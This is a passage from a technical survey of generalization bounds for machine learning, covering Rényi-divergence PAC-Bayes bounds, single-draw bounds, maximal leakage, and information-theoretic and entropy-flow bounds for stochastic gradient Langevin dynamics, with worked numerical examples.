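The KL bound limits the risk averaged over the posterior $\rho$, but training a network once gives a single draw from $\rho$. For example, the average risk is 0.10 if a fifth of the draws have a risk of 0.5 and the rest make no errors.

The KL bound also needs the exponential average $\mathbb{E}_\pi\mathbb{E}_S[e^h]$ to be finite. Bounded losses guarantee this for the choices of $h$ used so far. Sub-Gaussian losses also work, and *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation* (Dupuis and Şimşekli, 2024) proves a bound of $2\nu\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(3/\delta))/n}$ on the gap for them. If the loss is squared error and the tails of the label distribution decay only polynomially, the average of $e^{\lambda|R-\hat R_S|}$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, so this method gives no two-sided bound.

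### Hölder's inequality as a change of measure

For a non-negative function $\phi$, we can write the posterior average as a prior average weighted by the density ratio. Hölder's inequality with exponents $\alpha>1$ and $\alpha'=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ then separates the ratio from $\phi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\rho}{\pi}\,\phi\Big]\le\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big]\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi^{\alpha'}\big]\Big)^{1/\alpha'}.$$

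Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\alpha'$ turns the first factor into the Rényi divergence:

$$\alpha'\ln\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi]\le D_\alpha(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi^{\alpha'}\big].$$

Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence*, use this inequality instead of Donsker and Varadhan's and leave the rest of the PAC-Bayes proof as it was. With $\phi=|R-\hat R_S|$, Markov's inequality over data sets gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $\rho$ at once,

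$$\big|R(\rho)-\hat R_S(\rho)\big|\le e^{D_\alpha(\rho\|\pi)/\alpha'}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\mathbb{E}_S\big|R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\big|^{\alpha'}}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha'}.$$

Only the moment of order $\alpha'$ has to be finite, which is the 11th moment at $\alpha=1.1$ and the second at $\alpha=2$. If the loss of every model has variance at most $v$, the squared gap of a fixed model averages at most $v/n$, so the order-2 bound is $\sqrt{v\,e^{D_2}/(n\delta)}$ even when the loss is unbounded. But the divergence is larger at higher orders. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it nearly doubles from order 1.1 to order 2.

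A bigger problem is that the bound now grows exponentially with the divergence. For losses between 0 and 1 we have $v=1/4$, and the order-2 bound is below 1 only if $D_2<\ln(4n\delta)$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this requires $D_2<7.6$, whereas the KL bound still limits the gap to 0.22 when the KL divergence is 1,000.

With $\phi=e^{h/\alpha'}$, the divergence is no longer in an exponent, and Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}_\rho[h]\le D_\alpha(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$. Bégin and colleagues note that this is Donsker and Varadhan's inequality with a larger divergence, so it has no advantage for bounding an average.

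Their experiment tested the bounds with a small divergence. They drew training sets with replacement from a table of 8,124 mushrooms, which let them compute the true risk exactly. AdaBoost, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote, then put weights on 440 or 500 fixed classifiers. With a uniform prior over at most 500 classifiers, Rényi divergence of any order is at most $\ln500\approx6.2$. The Rényi bound at $\alpha=1.1$ was slightly tighter than the KL bound. When the classifiers were weak, the Hölder step lost much less than the Donsker–Varadhan step, but the loss from Markov's inequality cancelled most of that gain. The order-2 bound on the plain gap was significantly looser than either. The divergence can be in the thousands for a neural network, so the averaged Rényi bound looks unattractive there unless the loss has heavy tails.

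### A guarantee for one trained model

Rényi divergence is more useful for a single draw. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, prove the starting point in a few lines. Let $S$ be the data, $W\sim\rho_S$ the trained model and $f(S,w)$ any function, and define

$$Y=\exp\Big(f(S,W)-\ln\frac{\rho_S(W)}{\pi(W)}\Big).$$

Averaging $Y$ over $W\sim\rho_S$ cancels $\rho_S$ and leaves at most the prior average of $e^f$. So the overall mean of $Y$ is at most $\xi=\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}[e^{f(S,w)}]$, and by Markov's inequality $Y\le\xi/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a loss between 0 and 1, take $f=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(w)\|R(w))$, for which $\xi\le2\sqrt n$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the data and the draw of $W$,

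$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(W)\,\big\|\,R(W)\big)\le\frac1n\Big(\ln\frac{\rho_S(W)}{\pi(W)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big).$$

This *single-draw* or *disintegrated* bound has the same form as the averaged one, but uses the log density ratio at the trained model instead of its average. Catoni and, separately, Blanchard and Fleuret gave earlier versions in 2007. The bound holds for one training algorithm fixed in advance, so unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, it doesn't let us choose the posterior after seeing the data.

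The proof doesn't require $\pi$ to be independent of the data. We use independence only to bound $\xi$, because we can't swap the averages without it. Rivasplata and colleagues bound $\xi$ another way for a Gibbs distribution that depends on the training set. With this distribution as both prior and posterior, they get a gap of order $1/\sqrt n+\beta/n$. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) extends single-draw bounds beyond bounded losses.

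In most training algorithms nobody can evaluate $\rho_S(W)$, so we need a limit on the log ratio that holds for most draws. The KL divergence gives only its mean. The Rényi divergence controls its upper tail, because the definition of $D_\alpha$ rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim\rho}\Big[\Big(\frac{\rho(W)}{\pi(W)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]=e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(\rho\|\pi)},$$

and Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta'$ over the draw,

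$$\ln\frac{\rho(W)}{\pi(W)}\le D_\alpha(\rho\|\pi)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{\alpha-1}.$$

At infinite order, the last term vanishes and the bound holds for every draw. An order close to 1 keeps $D_\alpha$ near the KL divergence but makes the last term large.

If the posterior and prior are Gaussians with the same variance and KL divergence $K$, the log ratio at a draw from the posterior is Gaussian with mean $K$ and variance $2K$. At $K=1{,}000$, it is below 1,074 in 95% of draws. If we split $\delta=0.05$ equally between the two steps and take $n=10{,}000$ and zero training error, the best order is about 1.06 and the single-draw bound on the risk is 0.107, compared with 0.096 for the averaged KL bound. Order 2 gives 0.18, because it adds about 940 to the divergence relative to the best order and takes only about 57 off the confidence term. The single-draw bound is therefore only slightly looser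 than the averaged bound here, provided that we can control the divergence at orders only slightly above 1.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021; published in 2024 as *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*) prove a similar result using Hölder's and Markov's inequalities. Its confidence term is larger by $\ln(2/\delta)$, which hardly matters at these sizes. They accept that their bound should usually be looser than the one with the log ratio, but argue that it is more practical for training. If we train a network by minimising the bound, the log ratio changes with every draw of the noise and makes the objective erratic, while $D_2$ between two Gaussians depends only on the distance between their means.

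They tested this on neural networks in three classification tasks. They trained a prior on part of the training data, then trained further on the rest by minimising each bound. On the hardest task, with noise variance $10^{-6}$ and the larger of two learning rates, the three bounds that use the log ratio were all above 0.94, while the Rényi bound was 0.32, with a training error of about 0.30. This gap comes mostly from differences in optimisation. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the log-ratio bounds on the easiest task also fell, from around 0.05 or 0.06 to below 0.02. The low bounds also depend on the prior having already learned the task from other data, so that the final stage barely moves the weights. The bounds certify the finished model but don't explain how the first stage generalised.

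The confidence term is smallest at infinite order, but $D_\infty$ is often infinite. It is most useful when the training process has a known stationary distribution, because $D_\infty$ from that distribution never increases during training, as Maurer and colleagues prove.

### When the Rényi divergence is infinite

Let the posterior be $N(0,3)$ and the prior $N(0,1)$. The KL divergence is $\tfrac12(3-1-\ln3)\approx0.45$, which looks harmless, but the order-2 Rényi divergence is infinite. For a posterior variance $s^2$ and prior variance $\sigma^2$, the integral in the definition of $D_\alpha$ is proportional to

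$$\int\exp\Big(-\frac{w^2}{2}\Big[\frac{\alpha}{s^2}-\frac{\alpha-1}{\sigma^2}\Big]\Big)\,dw.$$

It converges only if the bracket is positive, so

$$D_\alpha<\infty\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}<\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

With a variance ratio of 3, this means $\alpha<1.5$. The divergence grows quickly as it approaches that limit:

| Order $\alpha$ | 1 (KL) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.49 | 1.5 or more |
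|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_\alpha(N(0,3)\,\Vert\,N(0,1))$ | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 3.44 | ∞ |

The posterior puts too much probability far from zero, where the prior's density is tiny. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows like $w^2$, but Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself, which grows exponentially in $w^2$. The single-draw bound still works, because the log ratio at a draw is $\xi^2-0.55$ with $\xi$ standard normal, which is below 3.3 in 95% of draws. Our tail limit is weaker, with a best value of 8.7 at an order of about 1.45.

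If we swap the two distributions, the Rényi divergence is finite at every order. For a posterior $N(0,1)$ and a prior $N(0,3)$, KL is 0.22 and the infinite-order divergence is $\tfrac12\ln3\approx0.55$. For Gaussians, a prior at least as wide as the posterior in every direction keeps the divergence finite at all finite orders. Infinite order needs a strictly wider prior whenever the means differ. A prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian also works for a Gaussian posterior. Dupuis and Şimşekli use a prior whose density falls only polynomially, although they do so because the noise in their training process has heavy tails.

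The prior should be only slightly wider than the posterior, because every parameter adds to the divergence. For the Inception network, if the means agree and the prior's variance is three times the posterior's, KL is about 356,000, seven times the number of training images. If the prior's variance is only 10% larger, KL is about 3,600, $D_2$ about 6,800 and $D_\infty$ about 79,000. Such a small difference is hard to arrange when training determines the posterior's variance. Viallard and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the same variance for both distributions.

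### Bounding the probability of a bad event

Hölder's inequality also applies to the indicator of an event $E$, the function that is 1 when $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$P(E)\le\big(Q(E)\,e^{D_\alpha(P\|Q)}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, derive the same inequality by data processing. Replacing the outcome with a yes or no for whether $E$ happened can't increase the divergence, and dropping one of the two remaining terms gives the result.

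Now let $P$ be the joint distribution of the data and the trained model, and let $Q$ pair the data with an independent draw from the prior. Take $E$ to be the event that the training error is so far below the true risk that $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S\|R)$ exceeds some threshold. Under $Q$ the model doesn't depend on the data, so an ordinary tail bound limits the probability of $E$. The inequality then carries the limit over to $P$. Guan and colleagues apply this to the worst possible algorithm on a finite set of models, which picks the one with the largest deviation, and obtain with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $w$,

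$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(w)\,\big\|\,R(w)\big)\le\frac1n\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any model. The KL bound, for a posterior concentrated on $w$, has $\ln(1/\pi(w))+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ in the bracket. With a uniform prior, the new bound is better when

$$\alpha>1+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(2\sqrt n)}.$$

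At $\delta=0.025$, the order-2 bound is tighter than the KL bound only for more than 400 examples, but bounds of large order are always tighter. In an experiment on two-dimensional classification with 50 candidate models, the limit of infinite order gives 0.076 at $n=100$, against 0.106 for the KL bound. This limit is the ordinary union bound, so the framework closes a known gap between PAC-Bayes and the union bound for a single chosen model. With a non-uniform prior the advantage can vanish, because the prior probability of the least likely model sets the penalty for every model. Rényi bounds also remove at most the KL bound's $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term, which is 5.3 at $n=10{,}000$ and too small to matter when the divergence is in the thousands.

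Instead of fixing a prior, we can minimise the joint divergence over all priors. The minimum is *Sibson's mutual information* of order $\alpha$, $I_\alpha(S,W)$, which tends to the usual mutual information as $\alpha$ tends to 1. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, prove that for a sub-Gaussian loss

$$\Pr\big(|R(W)-\hat R_S(W)|>\varepsilon\big)\le2\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\Big[I_\alpha(S,W)-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\nu^2}\Big]\Big).$$

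At order 1 the right side is 2 and the bound is useless. At infinite order $I_\alpha$ becomes the *maximal leakage*, which for finite sets of data and models is

$$\mathcal L(S\to W)=\ln\sum_w\max_s\Pr(W=w\mid S=s),$$

with the maximum over data sets that can occur. A leakage of 1,000 with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ limits the gap to 0.22 for losses between 0 and 1. The same amount of ordinary mutual information gave only 2.0 in Xu and Raginsky's high-probability bound, because there the failure probability enters as $1/\delta$ and here as $\ln(1/\delta)$.

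Leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be much larger. For a deterministic algorithm, it is the logarithm of the number of models that the algorithm can output. In the coin-flip problem, where the output is the fraction of heads in 100 flips, leakage is $\ln101\approx4.6$ and mutual information is 3.0.

Adding noise doesn't always reduce the leakage enough to give a useful bound. Suppose training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to each weight at the end, and that, depending on the data, the weights before noise can lie anywhere in a box with sides of length $2s$. The leakage is then $\ln(1+2/\sqrt{2\pi})\approx0.59$ per weight, or about 970,000 for the Inception network. It is this large because the maximum inside the sum counts every place the weights could have gone, whereas a KL bound depends only on how far they went on the actual data.

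Leakage does have an advantage for training in many steps, because one can bound the leakage of a whole run by bounding each step separately. Esposito and colleagues use the fact that the leakage through two successive outputs is at most the leakage through the first plus the conditional leakage through the second given the first, even if the second step uses the result of the first.

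## Adding up the information leaked at each training step

Like maximal leakage, mutual information can be bounded one step at a time. This is useful for SGLD because a network's next weights are exactly Gaussian given the current weights and the minibatch, whereas nobody can compute the distribution of the weights after thousands of steps. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) used these Gaussian steps to bound the information leaked over a whole run in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*.

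### The sum over steps

Let $Z_k$ be the minibatch at step $k$ and $W_0,\dots,W_K$ the iterates, with a starting point $W_0$ that ignores the data. The choice of minibatches must not depend on the weights. Then

$$I(W_K;S)\le I(W_{0:K};S)\le I(W_{0:K};Z_{1:K})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}I(W_k;Z_{1:K}\,|\,W_{0:k-1}).$$

Both inequalities follow from the data processing inequality, since the last iterate is one part of the trajectory and the data affect the trajectory only through the minibatches. The equality follows from the chain rule.

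To bound one term, we fix the previous weights. The next weights are a known point, minus $\eta$ times the minibatch gradient, plus Gaussian noise. Weight decay only shifts the known point, so it adds no information about the data. This is a Gaussian channel from communication theory, with the gradient as its signal. The information transmitted is the entropy of the output (its average negative log density) minus the entropy of the noise.

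The noise has variance $2\eta/\beta$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, so its entropy is $\frac d2\ln(2\pi e\cdot2\eta/\beta)$. If the gradient's norm never exceeds $L$, the output has a mean squared distance of at most $\eta^2L^2+2\eta d/\beta$ from the known point. A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given mean square, so the output's entropy is at most $\frac d2\ln\big(2\pi e(\eta^2L^2/d+2\eta/\beta)\big)$. Subtracting gives

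$$I(W_k;Z_{1:K}\,|\,W_{0:k-1})\le\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\beta\eta L^2}{2d}\Big)\le\frac{\beta\eta L^2}{4}.$$

Pensia and colleagues allow any noise variance $s^2$ per weight. Their logarithm contains $\eta^2L^2/(ds^2)$, which matches this formula when $s^2=2\eta/\beta$. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) restates the result with $\beta\eta L^2/d$ in the logarithm, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. The original proof also contains a small mistake. It assumes that $W_k$ depends on the earlier iterates only through $W_{k-1}$, even when the data are unknown, which is false in general because earlier iterates carry information about the data. But the proof needs only an inequality, which holds because extra conditioning cannot raise entropy.

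With a sub-Gaussian loss of variance $\nu^2$, the bound on the average gap becomes

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W_K)-\hat R_S(W_K)]\big|\le\nu L\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k}.$$

The number of parameters $d$ no longer appears in the bound, because the total noise grows with $d$. But $d$ still matters indirectly, since larger networks often have larger gradients.

For example, with $\beta=n=50{,}000$, $\eta=0.01$ and $L=10$, each step can add 12,500 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the generalisation error is then 0.35 after one step and 1 after eight. Keeping the logarithm lowers these figures by less than 1% for a network the size of Inception. More data would not help if $\beta$ grew in proportion to $n$, because $n$ would cancel.

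The formula also cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, since $L$ is a worst case over all weights and examples.

The argument covers non-convex losses and any output computed from the iterates, such as their average. For a version with noisy momentum, the bound on the leaked information at most doubles. But the argument requires noise that spreads in every direction. Pensia and colleagues point out that the information can be infinite if the noise is confined to the surface of a sphere.

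The run also doesn't need to get near its stationary distribution. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) value this in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* because they suspect that SGLD does not get there in practice.

### Predicting the next gradient from other examples

The main weakness of the bound is $L$, which can be very large or infinite for a deep network. Negrea and colleagues note that a small change to the proof replaces it with the average squared gradient norm along the run. This still overestimates the information leaked, because if every example had the same gradient, a step could be large without depending on which examples were in the training set.

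They therefore pick a random subset of $m$ training examples and build the prior from it. The prior takes a Gaussian step with the same noise and minibatch indices as SGLD. It uses the actual gradients of minibatch examples in the subset and replaces the gradients of the others with the subset's average gradient. The prior can depend on the subset because the bound uses only the empirical risk on the other $n-m$ examples, and averaging over random subsets recovers the gap on the full training set.

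Let $\xi_k$ be the difference between the actual minibatch gradient and this prediction. The two possible next steps are Gaussians with the same variance and means $\eta\|\xi_k\|$ apart, so their KL divergence is

$$\frac{\eta^2\|\xi_k\|^2}{2\cdot2\eta/\beta}=\frac{\beta\eta}{4}\|\xi_k\|^2.$$

The paper's main text gives half this value, although a worked example in its appendix uses the correct one. Correcting the error multiplies the printed bounds by $\sqrt2$.

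The best choice is $m=n-1$, which leaves out a single example. With minibatches of 100 from 55,000 images, that example appears in one step out of 550. The prediction is exact in all the others, and they add nothing. For a loss between 0 and 1, the corrected bound is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(W_K)-\hat R_S(W_K)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{8n}\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_k]}{b}},$$

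where $b$ is the minibatch size and $V_k$ is the variance of the gradient across training examples, summed over coordinates. Pensia and colleagues' bound has $L^2$ in place of $V_k/b$. With the full batch, $b=n$, so the bound falls like $1/n$ at fixed $\beta$ and like $1/\sqrt n$ when $\beta$ grows in proportion to $n$.

In 2019, Negrea and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10. Their bound uses the sum of squared prediction errors, which was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the sum of squared gradient norms in an earlier bound by Mou and colleagues. Because the bound takes a square root, it was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than the earlier one. On MNIST, it also stayed below 1 for many more epochs.

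But adding noise to get a smaller bound makes training worse. With less noise, the MNIST network had a training error of 3.2% and a gap of 0.9 points after five epochs. With more noise, the gap was only 0.16 points but the training error was 5.2%.

### Using the earlier iterates

Even a good prediction of each gradient leaves an error at every step, and these errors add up. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam et al., 2020) reduces later terms in the sum by using what the earlier iterates have revealed.

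This approach starts from the pairs of examples used in conditional mutual information, where a coin flip decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. For one random pair, the prior uses both candidates, the other $n-1$ training examples and all earlier iterates, but not the result of the coin flip. It predicts the next step with a weighted average of the two candidates' gradients.

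The weights come from a statistical test. For each candidate, subtract the step it would have produced from the step that SGLD took. What remains should look like the added noise, so the candidate with the smaller residuals (scaled by the noise level and summed over steps) is more likely to be the one in the training set. If $p_k$ is the weight on the correct candidate and $\zeta_k$ the difference between the candidates' gradients, step $k$ adds

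$$\frac{\beta\eta}{4n^2}\,\|\zeta_k\|^2\,(1-p_k)^2$$

to the KL divergence. The weight starts at 1/2, and as it approaches 1, the sum stops growing. A large gradient difference is therefore expensive when it occurs but makes the test easier afterwards.

If the weight stays at 1/2 and no gradient exceeds $L$, the bound on the gap is $L\sqrt{\beta\sum_k\eta_k}/(\sqrt2\,n)$. Haghifam and colleagues say the earlier bound of Negrea and colleagues is better by a constant factor. That factor is the missing $\sqrt2$, so the two bounds agree for large $n$ after the correction.

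The table gives errors and bounds, in per cent, for four networks trained with full-batch Langevin steps, averaged over 100 runs. The bound based on gradient norms comes from Li, Luo and Qiao, and the one based on prediction errors comes from Negrea and colleagues.

| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
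| Steps | 900 | 700 | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| Training error | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Measured gap | 0.88 | 0.55 | 3.7 | 32.9 |
| Bound from gradient norms | 600 | 245 | 599 | 20,754 |
| Bound from prediction errors | 68 | 21 | 83 | 4,113 |
| Bound that also uses earlier iterates | 45 | 17 | 48 | 72 |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-10. The two candidates' gradients differ a lot there, so after about 600 steps the test almost always picks the right candidate and the bound levels off. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the test does only slightly better than guessing, and the last two bounds are close. Tuning the function that turns the test result into a weight lowers the values in the last row to between 13 and 63.

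These bounds are non-vacuous but loose. On MNIST they are 30 to 50 times the measured gap. On CIFAR-10 they are only about twice the gap, but adding the training error gives a bound of 81% on the test error, compared with an actual error of 42% and 90% for random guessing. The bounds also hold only on average over data sets and runs.

Maurer and colleagues write that bounds of this kind hold equally for random labels and are therefore vacuous for overparametrised models once $\beta$ exceeds $n$. This objection is fair for formulas based on a worst-case $L$, but too strong for bounds based on measured gradients, which can differ between true and random labels. In the fully connected MNIST experiment, the noise schedule corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 60,000 at the start and 4.6 million at the end, both above $n=20{,}000$, and the bound is still 45%, though the run lasted only 900 steps.

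*Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) extends the comparison with communication channels. Its bounds depend on the data distribution and also apply to federated learning and differentially private SGD, which adds noise to protect the training data.

### Why the total grows with training time

With a fixed step size and fixed noise, the sum of Pensia and colleagues is $\beta L^2\eta K/4$, or $\beta L^2t/4$ in terms of the training time $t=\eta K$, so taking smaller steps doesn't reduce it if the training time stays the same. If the step size decays as $\eta_k=c/k$, the sum grows only like $\ln K$, and if it decays geometrically, the sum stays finite. But these schedules work by shortening the training time, and the sum still grows by $\beta L^2/4$ per unit of time.

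The earlier one-parameter example, with loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, $n=100$ and $\beta=100$, shows where the growth comes from. Run full-batch SGLD from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.01$. Everything is Gaussian, so we can calculate the information exactly. Each step gives one noisy reading of the data mean $\bar z$, with noise variance $2/(\beta\eta)=2$, while $\bar z$ itself varies between data sets with variance only $1/n=0.01$. In nats:

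| Steps | In the last iterate | In the whole trajectory | Sum with each step counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 0.34 | 3.11 | 249 |

The last column grows linearly because it counts every reading as if it were the first, although all of them are readings of the same number. The information in the whole trajectory is $\tfrac12\ln(1+K\beta\eta/2n)$, which grows only logarithmically. Futami and Fujisawa attribute the linear growth to bounding all the iterates together, but in this example most of it comes from the repeated counting. Haghifam and colleagues reduce the repetition by using earlier iterates to predict later steps.

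But their method still measures the information leaked by the whole trajectory, and a long enough trajectory can contain enough information to identify the training example in each pair even if the final weights do not. With small steps and the best possible predictor, identifying one example takes $\ln2$ nats, so the bound could level off as high as 1.18, the same limit as the conditional bound.

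The first column stops growing because later steps erase information from earlier ones. Each step shrinks the current weight by about 1% and adds fresh noise, so after a few hundred steps the early noise has almost no effect on the weight. Someone who had recorded every iterate could average all the readings of $\bar z$, but the final weight alone doesn't allow this. The chain-rule sums can't reflect the erasure because their terms are all non-negative, so a later step can never lower the total. Futami and Fujisawa avoid the problem by tracking the divergence of the current iterate alone, which requires extra assumptions about the shape of the loss.

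## How KL divergence decays during Langevin training

In continuous time, one equation describes how the distribution of the weights changes, so we can track the distribution of the current weights without tracking the rest of the trajectory. *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses this equation to show that each gradient's contribution to the KL divergence decays exponentially as training continues. Later papers call the method *entropy flow*.

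### The rate of change of the divergence

With $\lambda=1/(\beta\sigma^2)$ for the strength of the weight decay, the earlier Fokker–Planck equation for the density of the weights reads

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t\,(\nabla L_S+\lambda w)+\frac1\beta\nabla\rho_t\Big).$$

This is a conservation law. Probability can move, but its total stays 1. The gradient and weight decay carry probability, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones.

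Now take the prior $\pi=N(0,\sigma^2I)$, whose variance matches the weight decay. Its log density has gradient $\nabla\ln\pi=-w/\sigma^2=-\beta\lambda w$, so $\lambda w=-\beta^{-1}\nabla\ln\pi$, and the weight decay merges with the noise:

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t\nabla L_S+\frac1\beta\,\rho_t\nabla\ln\frac{\rho_t}{\pi}\Big).$$

To differentiate $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)=\int\rho_t\ln(\rho_t/\pi)\,dw$, we need only the change in the factor $\rho_t$ outside the logarithm. The change inside it contributes $\int\partial_t\rho_t\,dw$, which is zero. Integrating by parts, which requires the density to fall off quickly at infinity, gives

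$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)=-\frac1\beta\,I(\rho_t\|\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\Big\langle\nabla L_S,\nabla\ln\frac{\rho_t}{\pi}\Big\rangle,\qquad I(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big\|^2.$$

$I(\rho\|\pi)$ is the *relative Fisher information*. The term containing it comes from the noise and weight decay, and it can only lower the KL divergence. The other term comes from the data, and it raises the divergence when gradient descent pushes the weights towards regions where the posterior is already dense compared with the prior. If training starts from the prior, the log ratio of posterior to prior density is constant and both terms are zero, so the divergence grows slowly at first even when the gradient is large.

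### From the Fisher information back to KL

This formula is exact, but neither term on the right is a function of the KL divergence, so we can't solve it directly. Two inequalities fix this. Young's inequality splits the inner product into squares,

$$-\Big\langle\nabla L_S,\nabla\ln\frac{\rho_t}{\pi}\Big\rangle\le\frac\beta2\|\nabla L_S\|^2+\frac1{2\beta}\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{\rho_t}{\pi}\Big\|^2,$$

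and uses up half of the Fisher information in doing so:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)\le-\frac1{2\beta}I(\rho_t\|\pi)+\frac\beta2\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\|\nabla L_S\|^2.$$

The *log-Sobolev inequality* then turns the remaining half into KL divergence. A distribution $\pi$ satisfies it with constant $\kappa$ if, for every $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\kappa}\,I(\rho\|\pi).$$

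It means that if the log ratio is nearly flat wherever $\rho$ has mass, $\rho$ must be close to $\pi$. This is not true of every prior. For example, the prior could have two equal Gaussian humps of variance 1, centred at $-5$ and $5$, and the posterior could be the right-hand hump. The density ratio is then almost exactly 2 wherever the posterior has mass, so the relative Fisher information is only about 0.00002, but the KL divergence is $\ln2\approx0.69$. This prior therefore has a $\kappa$ below 0.00002, whereas a single hump has $\kappa=1$. Noise rarely carries the weights from one hump to the other, so the information about which hump they are in takes a very long time to disappear.

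Gross proved the inequality for Gaussians, with $\kappa=1/\sigma^2$ in any number of dimensions. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019) reviews further cases. If $-\ln\pi$ curves upwards at least as strongly as it does for a Gaussian with variance $1/\kappa$, a result of Bakry and Émery gives the inequality with constant $\kappa$. The inequality still holds after a bounded change to $\ln\pi$, but with a smaller constant.

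For our prior, the inequality gives $I/(2\beta)\ge\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}/\beta=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)\le-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)+\frac\beta2\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\|\nabla L_S\|^2.$$

The last step is Grönwall's lemma. Multiplying both sides by $e^{\lambda t}$ makes the KL terms combine into the derivative of $e^{\lambda t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)$, and integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

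$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)\le e^{-\lambda T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi)+\frac\beta2\int_0^Te^{-\lambda(T-t)}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_S(W_t)\|^2\,dt.$$

The term with $\rho_0$ is zero when training starts from the prior. Otherwise it is positive but shrinks as training continues. For example, if the initial weights of the Inception network have half the prior's variance, their KL divergence from the prior is about 159,000, but by $\lambda T=5$ this adds only about 1,070 to the bound.

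Mou and colleagues state the Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality as $\mathrm{KL}\le\sigma^2I$. This is true, but the constant is twice as large as necessary, so their decay rate is $\lambda/2$ instead of $\lambda$. For a long run with a steady squared gradient, this doubles the bound. Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, start from the same Gaussian with the same weight decay and use the sharp constant.

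### The bound on the gap

Substituting the result into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives, for a loss between 0 and 1 and with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every training time $T$ at once,

$$R(\rho_T)\le\hat R_S(\rho_T)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\bigg(\frac\beta2\int_0^Te^{-\lambda(T-t)}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_S(W_t)\|^2\,dt+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\bigg)}.$$

One can estimate the expectation by averaging over repeated runs on the same data.

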